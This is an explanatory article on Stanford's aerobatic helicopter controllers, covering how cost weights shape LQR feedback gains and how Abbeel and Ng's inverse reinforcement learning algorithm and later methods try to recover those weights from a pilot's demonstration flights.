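# Inverse reinforcement learning and the cost weights of Stanford's aerobatic helicopter

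## What was the Stanford helicopter project, and where did a cost function enter it?

The Stanford autonomous helicopter project developed computer controllers that flew aerobatics with radio-controlled helicopters. Its researchers were Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and a group of graduate students that included Pieter Abbeel and Adam Coates. Its best-known results appeared between 2006 and 2010. Writers on artificial intelligence often cite it as an early success of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a goal from the behaviour of someone presumably pursuing it. The goal in the helicopter work was expressed as a cost function, a formula that gives a whole flight a single number, which is lower for better flights.

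The team built its aircraft from off-the-shelf kits for competition-class models, about 1.4 metres long and weighing 5 kilograms, and added motion sensors and a radio link. The main computer stayed on the ground. It worked out the helicopter's position and motion from the sensors and from satellite navigation or cameras on the field, and sent back commands ten times a second in the 2006 work and twenty times a second later. The computer had control only while a human pilot held down a switch on the transmitter. The commands set four inputs. Two tilt the helicopter forwards or sideways, one turns the tail, and the fourth, the collective pitch, sets how hard the main rotor pushes. With negative collective the rotor pushes the other way, which makes inverted flight possible. A helicopter is harder to control than an aeroplane. The rotor pushes only along its own axis, so a helicopter standing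 on its nose in the middle of a flip cannot stop itself from falling until it has turned further. The helicopter's response to the controls also depends on the air that the rotor has already stirred up, which is hard to measure.

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, reported the first autonomous flights of four manoeuvres: a flip and a roll at low speed, and two "funnels", steeply pitched circles flown sideways with the tail or the nose towards the centre. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, added the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground, and an airshow of a dozen or so manoeuvres in rapid sequence. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*,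 covered the whole programme, including 25 landings without engine power, none of which caused damage, and "chaos", a run of flips on the spot while the helicopter also spins about its vertical axis at about 320 degrees a second. Stanford's project page dates the videos of the first airshow and of chaos to November 2007, so the flights came before the papers.

### The four parts of the controller

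The helicopter's state at any instant is its position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. A policy is a rule that gives the control inputs for each state at each moment of the flight. Nobody can write down a good policy directly, so the team treated the search for one as an optimisation problem. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and inputs, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over the flight. Control engineers usually minimise a cost instead, which is equivalent because cost is reward with its sign reversed.

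A reward function is of no use without a model that predicts where a given input will take the helicopter. *Technical Perspective: The Ultimate Pilot Program* (2009), a commentary in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes the model as covering how the vehicle works and the reward function as covering what the pilot is trying to do. In lecture slides that use the helicopter as an example, Ng lists three jobs for the engineer: building a simulator, choosing a cost function, and running an algorithm that minimises the cost in simulation. The sample cost on the slide is the squared distance between where the helicopter is and where it should be.

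Even that small formula includes a target. Once it covers speed, orientation and control effort as well as position, it also needs weights that set how much each one counts. The target and the weights can come from quite different sources. Separating them gives four parts: the dynamics model, the target trajectory, the cost weights and the optimiser.

The dynamics model is a set of equations that predict the helicopter's linear and rotational acceleration from its current motion, the direction of gravity and the four control inputs. Adding up the accelerations over time gives a simulated flight. The team took the form of the equations from physics and estimated the coefficients from recorded flights. Five minutes of flight data were enough for the flips and rolls of 2006. The team recorded all of it upright because the sensors worked less well upside down. For the later manoeuvres, they started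 with 20 minutes of data, then fitted corrections for each stretch of each manoeuvre after finding that the general model's predictions of vertical acceleration were off by as much as three times the acceleration due to gravity.

The target trajectory is the path of positions, orientations and speeds that the helicopter is meant to follow. The team wrote it by hand in 2006 and estimated it from a pilot's repeated demonstrations in the later work. Writing one by hand is harder than it sounds, because no helicopter can exactly follow even a fair description of a flip, such as "turn through 360 degrees without moving."

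The cost weights are multipliers that determine, for example, how much an error in position counts against an error in orientation or an abrupt movement of the controls. In 2006, members of the team set them by hand, using a pilot's recorded flight for comparison.

The optimiser came from control theory and is built on the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. This method handles the special case in which the dynamics are linear (the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and inputs, plus noise) and the cost is quadratic (it grows with the square of the errors and inputs). In that case a computer can find the best policy exactly by working backwards from the end of the flight. At the final step, the cost is a quadratic function of the error. One step earlier, the best input minimises the cost of that step plus the expected cost of the next state. Because the dynamics are linear,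 this sum is also quadratic, so there is a formula for its minimum. The computer repeats this for each earlier step back to the start. The result is a set of gains for every moment of the flight, and multiplying the current errors by the current gains gives the control inputs.

Helicopter dynamics are not linear, and the team dealt with this by solving a series of LQR problems. The procedure runs as follows:

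1. Simulate a flight under the current policy.
2. Replace the true dynamics with linear equations that hold approximately for small departures from that flight.
3. Solve the resulting LQR problem, adopt its solution as the new policy, and start again.

The cost was already quadratic, so only the dynamics needed approximating. Abbeel and colleagues called this procedure differential dynamic programming (DDP) in 2006. They corrected the name in a note to the 2010 paper, explaining that they had always used Gauss-Newton LQR, which leaves out a higher-order term that DDP includes. The correction doesn't affect any results, but the early and late papers use different names for the same method.

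The procedure can fail if its starting point is bad. Starting from the target trajectory, the obvious choice, did not work for the flips and rolls of 2006 because the handwritten target was too far from anything the helicopter could fly. To solve this, the team began with a simulation in which the next state was a weighted average of the target state, with a weight of 0.999, and the dynamics model's prediction. Over successive rounds they lowered the target's weight to zero, so the final simulation used the model alone.

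In the later work, the computer also solved the problem again at every control step during the flight, looking two seconds ahead from wherever the helicopter was. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. It helps most in wind, because a gust can push the helicopter so far off course that linear equations prepared on the ground are no longer accurate.

An optimiser can at most find the best policy for the model and cost function that the engineers supply. Ng's slides illustrate this with an exercise in which the controller flies much worse than the human pilot, and students have to decide whether to improve the simulator, change the cost function or change the algorithm. When a controller flies well, it is also hard to tell which part is responsible for its success.

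### Three uses of a pilot's flights

The team called its approach apprenticeship learning. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the term for any learning from an expert. Most of the methods they considered copied the expert, by recording what the expert does in each state and training a program to do the same. *Technical Perspective* describes an early attempt to fly a small plane this way. The copied policies failed badly whenever a disturbance put the aircraft into a state the training flights had not covered.

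The Stanford project instead used the pilot's flights to specify the optimisation problem. In *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2009) report learning the dynamics model, the target trajectories and the reward parameters (the cost weights) from demonstrations.

The team used a human pilot's flights, instead of automated exploration, to gather data for the helicopter model. The leading algorithms of the time explored by steering towards states where the model was still poor, which would crash a real helicopter. In 2006, Abbeel and colleagues fitted a model to the pilot's flights, computed a controller that worked in simulation, and tried it on the aircraft. If it flew badly, they added the data from the failed attempt and fitted the model again. They never needed more than three rounds. For the flip and roll controllers, the pilot flew no flips or rolls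 and only moved each of the four controls back and forth at varying speeds, so the data showed how the helicopter responds to its controls but not what anyone wanted it to do.

A target trajectory depends on what the pilot was attempting. In the later work, the pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, never perfectly. An algorithm then estimated the intended path from the better attempts.

Inverse reinforcement learning can be used to find the weights. Abbeel and Ng define it as the problem of deriving a reward function from observed behaviour. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights have to be found. In their example, a driver balances the distance to the car in front against speed, the kerb, pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted that they could write down the weights for this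 balance. An algorithm that recovered the weights from a demonstration would make that unnecessary. For the helicopter, the features are squared errors and measures of control effort, and the demonstration is a pilot's flight.

Whether estimating a trajectory also counts as inverse reinforcement learning is open to some dispute, and the team's own usage varies. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng treated trajectory-following separately. They mentioned a robot arm whose cost function penalised departures from a demonstrated path, and noted that such a method suits only tasks where the aim is to reproduce the path. Coates and colleagues likewise compared their trajectory algorithm with inverse reinforcement learning, which they described as related work that extracts "a reward function (rather than a trajectory)". But the 2010 paper presented the same algorithm under the heading "Learning a Reward Function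 from Multiple Demonstrations", and *Technical Perspective* applied the term inverse reinforcement learning to both the desired trajectories and the penalties for leaving them.

The wider usage has some justification, because the target is part of the cost function and changing it changes the cost of every flight. Still, a trajectory and a set of weights hold different kinds of information. The trajectory for a tic-toc specifies where the helicopter should be at each moment, and is useless for a loop. The weights determine which errors to accept when the helicopter cannot be where it should. The 2004 method was designed to recover that kind of trade-off.

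If estimating trajectories counts as inverse reinforcement learning, the method had a large part in the airshows almost by definition. Under the strict 2004 definition, only the weights count, so whether the project was a success for the method depends on how the team arrived at them and how much they mattered once the model, the trajectory and the optimiser were in place. How much did using a pilot's flights to set the weights contribute to what the helicopters could do?

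## What do the cost weights change in flight?

A helicopter in the middle of a manoeuvre usually has several errors at once. It may be a metre too low, slightly too fast and pitched a few degrees too far forward. The controller has only four inputs to correct all of this, and correcting one error often makes another worse. The cost weights determine which errors the controller corrects first, which it leaves, and how aggressively it moves the controls.

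### From weights to feedback gains

Let e(t) be the list of errors at time step t, meaning the differences between the helicopter's actual state and the target trajectory. Let u(t) be the list of control inputs. The cost of the whole flight is

J = Σ [ e(t)ᵀ Q e(t) + u(t)ᵀ R u(t) ]

where the sum runs over all the time steps. Q and R are matrices (square tables of numbers) that contain the weights for the errors and for the inputs. The helicopter's cost function had only squared terms, with no products of two different errors, so the weights all sit on the diagonals. To compute the cost, square every error and every input, multiply each square by its weight, and add up the results. Because of the squaring, an error of two metres costs four times as much as an error of one metre. Slides for a University of Washington robotics course, which use the Stanford helicopter as their example of LQR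 in action, reduce the choice of Q and R to two questions: which state errors matter, and how much the effort hurts.

LQR turns these weights into the gains that multiply the current errors. Lall, in *Linear quadratic regulator*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, derives the formula. Suppose that the errors follow the linear equation e(t+1) = A e(t) + B u(t), where A describes how errors carry over from one step to the next and B describes how the inputs change them. The lowest possible cost from time t to the end of the flight is then e(t)ᵀ P(t) e(t) for some matrix P(t), and the best input is

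u(t) = −K(t) e(t), with K(t) = (R + Bᵀ P(t+1) B)⁻¹ Bᵀ P(t+1) A

The bracket is the price of using the inputs. It includes R, for the effort itself, and a second term for the errors that the inputs will cause later. The factor Bᵀ P(t+1) A measures how much future cost the inputs can save by acting on the present errors. Q comes in through P, which the computer finds by working backwards from the end:

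P(t) = Q + Aᵀ P(t+1) A − Aᵀ P(t+1) B K(t)

If A, B and the weights are constant, P usually settles to a constant within a few steps, counting back from the end. In Lall's example, which has a 20-step horizon, the gains early in the run are the same whether the weight on the final error is zero, normal or very large.

### The smallest case

With one error and one input, it is possible to do the whole calculation by hand. Let the error follow x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with a cost of q x² + r u² at each step. Far from the end of the flight, P is a constant p, and the backward equation becomes p² = qp + qr. Its positive solution is p = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2, and the gain is k = p/(p + r). The controller applies u = −kx, so it removes a fraction k of the error at every step. With q fixed at 1, raising r has these effects:

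| Input weight r | Gain k | Steps until less than a tenth of the error is left | Lasting error under a steady push of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.270 | 8 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 24 | 10.5 |

The 2006 work used ten commands a second. At that rate, the first controller would take 0.3 seconds to remove nine tenths of an error, and the last would take 2.4 seconds. The right-hand column is for a disturbance like a steady wind, which adds 1 to the error at every step. The controller doesn't apply the input of −1 needed to cancel this until the error has grown to 1/k, so a controller of this kind never removes the error completely.

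The gain changes much less than the weight does. Raising r a hundredfold cuts k by a factor of about 6.5. When r is much larger than q, k is close to √(q/r), so halving the gain takes a fourfold increase in r. This helps anyone choosing weights, because a 20 percent error in one changes the gain by only about a tenth.

Multiplying both weights, q and r, by the same number doesn't change k. If both double, p doubles too, and the 2s cancel in k = 2p/(2p + 2r). The same cancellation happens in the matrix formula, so only the ratios between weights matter. A cost function with 24 weights therefore has 23 numbers to choose.

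A weight also means little without its units. If position errors are in metres, orientation errors are in radians, and both have a weight of 1, a position error of one metre has the same cost as an orientation error of one radian, or 57 degrees. Few pilots would consider those errors equally bad. For one metre to have the same cost as 10 degrees, the orientation weight has to be about 33 times the position weight.

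Lall also explains the weights geometrically. Each possible sequence of inputs is a point on a plot of total squared input against total squared error. The points fill a region, and the LQR solution always lies on its lower edge, where the error cannot be reduced without using more input. Raising the input weight moves the solution along the edge, towards less input and more error. No choice of weights gives a solution below the edge, whose position depends on the dynamics and the starting error. For the helicopter, the edge also depends on the target trajectory, and the computer's estimate of the edge is only as accurate as its model of the dynamics.

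### The helicopter's 24 features

In 2006 Abbeel and colleagues used 24 features, each with its own weight:

| Squared quantity | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Position errors | 3 |
| Velocity errors | 3 |
| Orientation errors | 3 |
| Errors in rate of rotation | 3 |
| Control inputs | 4 |
| Changes in each input since the last step | 4 |
| Accumulated errors | 4 |

The paper gives the total number of features, 24, and the kinds of feature, but does not list each one. The first six rows add up to 20, which leaves four for accumulated errors in the last row. Three of those are probably the accumulated orientation errors, one for each axis, but it is unclear what the fourth was.

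These few weights determine a very large number of gains. With 12 errors and four inputs, K has at least 48 entries, and the computer calculates a separate K for every time step. The tail-in funnel of 2006 lasted 80 seconds at ten steps a second, so its controller had more than 38,000 gains. Nobody could set that many by hand, but a person can set 24 weights. Even that is harder than it sounds, because each weight affects many of the gains and the dynamics link the errors to one another.

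In their 2010 paper, Abbeel and colleagues examined the matrix P for their later controllers. Each of its 17 eigenvalues measures how much a particular combination of errors adds to the expected future cost. For most of the trajectory, the six largest made up 97 percent of the total, so a few combinations accounted for nearly all of that cost. The team looked for combinations that dominated consistently but found none.

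### Hovering in a wind

Hovering is the simplest example of the conflict between position and orientation errors. The target is to stay level at a fixed point, but a helicopter cannot resist a sideways wind without tilting its rotor. In a steady wind, it has to lean into the wind to stay where it is, and the cost function counts that lean as an orientation error.

Suppose the weights produce a gain of 10 degrees of tilt per metre of position error, and holding still in the wind takes 5 degrees. The helicopter drifts downwind until its position error produces 5 degrees of tilt, so it settles half a metre from the target. Raising the orientation weight until the gain falls to 1 degree per metre keeps the helicopter more nearly level on its way to the same 5 degrees of tilt, but it then settles five metres from the target.

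The first setting looks better until a gust carries the helicopter six metres off and the gains produce a 60-degree tilt. At that angle only half of the rotor's push holds the helicopter up, so the rotor has to push twice as hard to keep it from sinking. With the second setting, the same gust produces a tilt of only 6 degrees. A quadratic cost has no built-in limit at which a tilt becomes unacceptable. A linear controller's response grows in proportion to the error, however large the error gets, and within the cost function the engineer can guard against extreme tilts only through the ratio between the weights.

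### Controls that switched too fast

In 2006, Abbeel and colleagues first computed controllers using a cost with weights on errors and inputs but not on changes in the inputs. On the real helicopter, these controllers tended to switch the inputs rapidly between low and high values, and they flew badly. The team then added a penalty on the change in each input from one step to the next, which worked well for the funnels.

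A weight on the inputs alone does little to prevent such switching, because an input that alternates between +1 and −1 has a square of 1 at every step, just like an input that stays at +1. The squared change is 4 at every step for the alternating input and 0 for the steady one, so only a penalty on changes distinguishes them.

Abbeel's course slides *CS 287* (2009) warn that standard LQR often generates high-frequency inputs on real systems, and that these usually result in poor control. An engineer can address this by adding the previous input to the state and treating the change in input as the new input. This gives another LQR problem with its own weight on changes, and setting that weight to zero recovers the original controller. Frequency shaping is a more general technique. The University of Washington's *LQ with Frequency Shaped Cost Function (FSLQ)* describes a version in which Q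 and R become functions of frequency, so an engineer can penalize fast oscillations of an input more heavily than slow movements.

An optimal controller can fly badly when its model is wrong. In the one-dimensional example, k lies between 0 and 1 for any positive weights, so the error always shrinks if the model is right. But suppose that every input takes effect two steps late and the model leaves out the delay. In the model, r = 1 corrects the error much faster than r = 10. On the delayed system, r = 1 gives a gain of 0.618, and the error swings from side to side indefinitely, repeating every ten steps. With r = 10, the error overshoots once, by about a fifth of its original size, and then settles.

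Delay was a practical concern for the helicopter too, because the filter that removed rotor vibration from the sensor readings also delayed them. In the team's simulator, this delay and noise in the estimates of the helicopter's state affected performance most. High gains also make noise worse, because the controller multiplies each measurement error by the gain and sends the result to the controls. Besides saving effort, penalties on inputs and on changes in input therefore limit how strongly the controller acts on a model and measurements that are partly wrong.

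The new penalty caused a problem for flips and rolls, which need some fast changes in the inputs, for example when the rotor has to reverse its push halfway through a flip. The team therefore split the calculation into two phases. The first found the best sequence of inputs for a simulated flight without noise. The second computed the feedback controller, with each input measured as a departure from that planned sequence, so it penalized only the sudden changes that were not part of the plan.

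### Errors that build up

A controller that responds only to the present error leaves a lasting error in a steady wind, as the one-dimensional example showed. Mistakes in the model have a similar effect. Engineers usually deal with this by adding up the error over time and feeding back the total as well. While an error persists, the total and the correction keep growing, even if the error stays small. The Stanford team did this for the orientation errors and multiplied the old total by 0.99 at each step. At ten steps a second, an error lost half its influence after about seven seconds.

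In the funnels, the helicopter's heading was off by 20 to 40 degrees when the cost function left out the accumulated heading error, and the controllers often failed entirely. With that term included, the helicopter flew twelve circuits of the tail-in funnel with a typical (root-mean-square) heading error of 15 degrees.

A heading error is this harmful because the linear equations behind the gains hold only near one orientation. If the heading is 40 degrees off, a tilt that should push the helicopter straight towards its target also pushes it sideways, with about 64 percent of the intended force. The inputs are then less suitable, which lets the orientation error grow and makes the equations even less accurate.

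The accumulated errors seemed to matter less for the flips and rolls. When the team added the accumulated *position* error, they saw no benefit, and increasing its weight often made the controllers unstable. This is a known danger of such terms, because the controller keeps correcting for past errors after the present error has gone, much as if its input were delayed. Yet by 2010 the team's controllers included accumulated errors for both orientation and position. The 2010 paper does not explain the change, but the target trajectories, the dynamics model and the way of solving the control problem in flight had all changed by then, so the earlier result may no longer have applied.

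### Choosing the terms and setting the weights

Most of these improvements came from changing which terms the cost function contained. The engineers added a penalty on control changes after they saw the controls switching, and a term for accumulated heading error after they saw the heading drift. The two-phase design still penalized changes in input but redefined what counted as an input.

Later manoeuvres needed different cost terms. For landings without engine power, the cost function for the flare (the stage that slows the helicopter just above the ground) included errors in velocity, rate of rotation, altitude, orientation and rotor speed, but not horizontal position. For chaos, the flips with a continuous spin, the cost function left out rotation about the vertical axis, and a separate target set the rate of spin.

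Setting the weights is a narrower task that starts once the list of terms is complete. For example, the first flip controller oscillated on the real helicopter, so the team increased the weight on changes in input, a term they already had. Sometimes a new weight can partly make up for a missing term. Raising the weight on the present heading error would have reduced the drift in the funnels, but it would also have raised the gains, and higher gains bring back the problems with delay and noise. Adding a term for the accumulated error let the team reduce the drift without relying on higher gains alone.

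The 2004 form of inverse reinforcement learning is also limited to this narrower task. It recovers weights from a pilot's behaviour, so it can remove a feature by giving it a weight of zero, but it cannot add one that the engineers left out.

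## How is inverse reinforcement learning supposed to find the weights?

The obvious way to infer a pilot's weights is to find weights that make the pilot's flight optimal. Lecture slides on Abbeel and Ng's work list several problems with this. Setting every weight to zero always succeeds, because every flight then has the same cost. Many other settings may fit equally well. If the pilot made mistakes, zero may be the only setting that fits.

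Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm avoids these problems because its goal is easier. It searches for a controller that performs as well as the pilot, and it uses weights only to find that controller.

### Feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward in state s is w\*·φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of k known features, each between 0 and 1, and w\* is the unknown list of true weights, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The expected total reward of a controller π is then w\*·μ(π), where

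μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(s(t)) ]

The entries of μ(π) are the controller's feature expectations, the expected total of each feature over a flight. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less, which keeps the totals finite.

An engineer can compute μ(π) without any weights by running the controller in a simulator and adding up the features. To estimate the pilot's feature expectations, μ_E, the engineer averages the feature totals over recorded flights.

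A controller with the same feature expectations as the pilot earns the same total reward under any weights, including the unknown true ones. If the match is only approximate, with μ(π) and μ_E at most ε apart, the two total rewards differ by at most ε for every permitted w\*. This holds whether or not the pilot is optimal.

### The loop

The algorithm finds such a match by repeating a few steps:

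1. Choose any controller to start with and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the pilot outperforms every controller found so far by the largest margin. The list of weights, treated as a vector, may have a length of at most 1.
3. If the margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best controller for these weights.
5. Compute the new controller's feature expectations and go back to step 2.

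Step 2, the inverse reinforcement learning step, is mathematically the same problem as training a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of points. One class contains only the pilot's feature expectations, and the other contains those of the controllers. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the "reward function" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every strategy found so far. The weights in any one round therefore reflect how the pilot still differs from the controllers, which can be quite different from what the pilot wants.

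A simpler version, the projection method, replaces step 2 with a formula. It keeps a running point μ̄, which starts at the first controller's feature expectations. When a new controller with feature expectations μ arrives, μ̄ moves to the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ:

μ̄(new) = μ̄ + [ (μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / (μ − μ̄)·(μ − μ̄) ] (μ − μ̄)

The next weights are w = μ_E − μ̄(new), and the margin is the length of w. A feature gets a positive weight if the pilot's total is higher than the running point's and a negative weight if it is lower. In Abbeel and Ng's tests on a simulated grid with 64 features, the projection method converged slightly faster than the other version.

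### What the guarantee covers

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O means "up to a constant factor". They also prove that m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) recorded flights are enough for the result to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of flights depends on the number of features, but not on the number of states or the complexity of the pilot's behaviour.

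For 24 features, a tolerance of 10 percent of the largest possible reward and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 33,000 flights in the worst case. Far fewer can be enough in practice. In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng gave the algorithm one two-minute demonstration of each of five driving styles. After 30 rounds per style, it found controllers that visibly imitated all five.

The guarantee is that the final controller's expected total reward, measured with the true weights w\*, is at most ε below the pilot's. It covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm doesn't necessarily recover the true reward. In the driving tests, they found that the weights generally made intuitive sense. For a driver who avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, collisions had a negative weight and the right lane had the largest positive weight of any lane. But for a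 driver who was supposed to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars, collisions had a small positive weight. The guarantee also holds only if the simulator is accurate, and the algorithm's weights often proved unsafe on the real helicopter.

The algorithm outputs a set of controllers, one from each round. Whatever the true weights are, at least one controller is nearly as good as the pilot, but which one depends on the weights. Abbeel and Ng suggest that an engineer test the controllers and choose one, as they did for the driving styles. Alternatively, a computer can pick a controller at random before each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature totals close to the pilot's. This mixture is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the pilot on average, even if no single controller behaves like the pilot.

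### A negative weight

The one-dimensional example from the discussion of LQR shows what can go wrong when the features are squared errors. The error follows x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the cost at each step is q x² + r u², and the controller applies u = −kx. Suppose that a pilot flies with a gain of k = 0.270, which is optimal for r = 10q, and that the flight starts at x = 1. The error shrinks by a factor of 1 − k at every step, so without discounting the feature totals are

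Σx² = 1 / (1 − (1−k)²) and Σu² = k² Σx²

These totals are 2.140 and 0.156 for the pilot. A first controller with equal weights has k = 0.618 and totals of 1.171 and 0.447. It uses almost three times as much squared input as the pilot, so r should rise relative to q.

The algorithm works with rewards, so the features are −x² and −u². Subtracting the controller's totals from the pilot's gives the first weights:

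(−2.140 + 1.171, −0.156 + 0.447) = (−0.969, 0.291)

The input weight is positive, as it should be, but the position weight is negative, so the reward, 0.969x² − 0.291u², increases with position error. A controller could push the error from 1 to 2 and leave it there, earning about 3.9 per step indefinitely with no further input. LQR has no solution for such a cost. Both versions of the algorithm have this problem, because with only one controller to compare, the weights that give the largest margin point along the difference between the two sets of totals.

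In Abbeel and Ng's original setting, a weight with the wrong sign is a temporary problem. Their features lie between 0 and 1 and later steps are discounted, so even a badly chosen reward has a finite total. The resulting controller would have far more error than the pilot, which would push the position weight back toward the right sign in the next round. The helicopter's squared errors have no upper limit, so the loop stops before it can correct the sign.

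An engineer already knows that errors and control effort are bad, and can require the weights to have the right signs. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2008) require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. They treat the problem as a game in which one player picks the controller and the other picks the weights under which that controller does worst compared with the expert. After each round, the algorithm multiplies every weight by a positive factor, so no weight can become negative. The factor is smaller for features on which the controller does better than the expert.

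A simplified version of this rule works in the example. After each round, multiply q by e raised to the controller's Σx² minus the pilot's, and multiply r by e raised to the controller's Σu² minus the pilot's:

| | r/q | Gain k | Σx² | Σu² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 1.171 | 0.447 |
| Round 2 | 3.5 | 0.409 | 1.536 | 0.257 |
| Round 3 | 7.1 | 0.311 | 1.905 | 0.184 |
| Round 4 | 9.3 | 0.279 | 2.084 | 0.162 |
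| Pilot | 10 | 0.270 | 2.140 | 0.156 |

Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of rounds grows with log k, while the 2004 bound grows with k log k. They also point out that matching feature totals makes the apprentice do almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly", whereas their method can outperform the expert.

For example, suppose a second pilot has the same Σx² of 2.140 but wastes input, with a Σu² of 0.359. A mixture that uses a gain of 0.618 on 78 percent of flights and 0.095 on the rest matches both totals exactly, which is a complete success by the standard of the 2004 guarantee. Yet a controller with a gain of 0.270 has the same position error and uses less than half the squared input, so it is better whenever input has a cost.

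### When behaviour determines the weights

In one dimension, the weights can be found without a loop. Rearranging the LQR formulas gives

q/r = k² / (1 − k)

A gain of 0.270 gives q/r = 0.1, so r = 10q. Without noise, one reading of the error and the input is enough to find k and therefore the ratio. The absolute size of the weights remains unknown because it doesn't affect the gain.

In larger problems, too, a flight can contain more information about the weights than the 2004 algorithm extracts. *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems* (Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl, 2013) tested the algorithm on random LQR problems with one weight per squared error or input and perfect observations. Over 50 trials, the average error was 0.003 in the feature totals but 0.17 in the weights, whose true values were between 0 and 1. The paper's own method, which looks for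 the weights that come closest to satisfying the conditions for an optimal flight, recovered them with an error below one ten-millionth.

In 1964, the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear controller is optimal for some quadratic cost. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965) summarises his answer for systems with one input. The controller must be stable, and its feedback must reduce the effect of variations in the system's components. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (Palan, Barratt and colleagues, 2020) describes a modern test that also handles several inputs. A computer searches for matrices Q, R and P that satisfy the LQR equations for the given gains. If there are none, the controller isn't optimal for any quadratic cost.

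If a suitable cost does exist, there may be many others. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) proves a limit on how many unknown parameters of the cost can be determined by observing a controller that replans at every step. With n errors and m inputs, the limit is mn, because the gain matrix has mn entries. For 12 errors and four inputs, that is 48. Once the overall scale is fixed, a cost with only squared terms has 15 unknowns. Full matrices Q and R, which also give weights to products of different errors or inputs, would have 87.

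A small example shows where the ambiguity comes from. Let y be a position error, v a velocity error and u the control input, with y(t+1) = y(t) + v(t) and v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t). Since y + v is the position error one step later, the cost (y+v)² + u² adds up the same squared position errors as the cost y² + u², but starts a step later. Over a long flight, the totals differ only by the square of the initial position error, which no input can change. Both costs therefore have the same best controller, and so does any weighted average of the two.

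Expanding (y+v)² gives y² + 2yv + v², which includes a product of two errors. The helicopter's cost function had no such products. Without them, only one ratio of weights fits the controller in this example. Nguyen and Dao (2026) note in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* that, with full matrices, infinitely many costs fit whenever there are fewer independent inputs than states. A helicopter has four inputs and at least 12 states, so using only squares is much of the reason its weights were recoverable in principle. Being below Jin and colleagues' limit is still necessary for recovery but doesn't guarantee it.

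The ambiguity may not matter if the aim is only to predict what the pilot will do. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) makes this point about a constructed case in which two costs produce the same gain. Jin and colleagues prove that all costs that reproduce the observed actions also produce the same actions as each other at every state on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the observed states. Further observations on that surface therefore add no information about the cost.

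The differences matter when the dynamics change. If v moved the position by only half as much per step, y + v would no longer be the next position error, and the two costs in the example would have different best controllers. So weights inferred from one kind of flight can reproduce that flight perfectly and still be wrong for another.

Short flights can provide extra information because the LQR gains change near the end. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the changing gains determine R uniquely if Q and the cost of the final error are known and no input's gains are a fixed combination of the others' throughout. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Yu and Ni, 2026) gives a method that recovers the dynamics as well as the weights. The method needs the final cost to be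 a known multiple of Q, and it becomes much less accurate when the gains vary little, as they do on a long, steady flight until just before the end. For problems with no end point, *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (2025) takes B and R as known. If the data cover only the states, its methods estimate A from a known Q, or Q from a known A. If the data also cover the inputs, even partially, they can estimate A first and then Q.

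### Noise, wrong models and imperfect pilots

Gains are fairly insensitive to the weights. This makes the weights easier to set by hand, but it also makes them harder to infer, because a small error in a gain causes a larger error in the weights. In the one-dimensional example, if an engineer measures the gain 10 percent too high, the estimate of r/q falls from 10 to 8, and if the measurement is 10 percent too low, the estimate rises to 12.8.

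More data doesn't always help. If the noise in the position readings has a mean square one quarter that of the true errors, fitting a line to the pilot's inputs against these readings gives a gain about 20 percent too low, however long the recording. The estimate of r/q then settles near 17 instead of 10. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) identifies observation noise as a reason it is hard to guarantee that estimates converge to the true cost. With several errors and inputs, inaccurate gains may not satisfy the LQR equations for any cost, so Nguyen and Dao look for the cost that comes closest.

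A wrong model can make a sensible pilot appear to prefer error. Suppose a pilot applies u = −1.2x to an aircraft that responds only half as strongly as the engineer's model predicts. On the real aircraft, each correction removes 60 percent of the error, which is optimal for q = 3.6r. In the engineer's model, the same gain overshoots the target, and the formula gives q/r = −7.2. No pair of positive weights can explain this pilot's behaviour in that model. Nguyen and Dao show that a standard LQR cost is generally not enough when the model is mismatched, and they add a term that multiplies states by inputs. The extra term makes the gains fit, but it partly reflects the error in the model.

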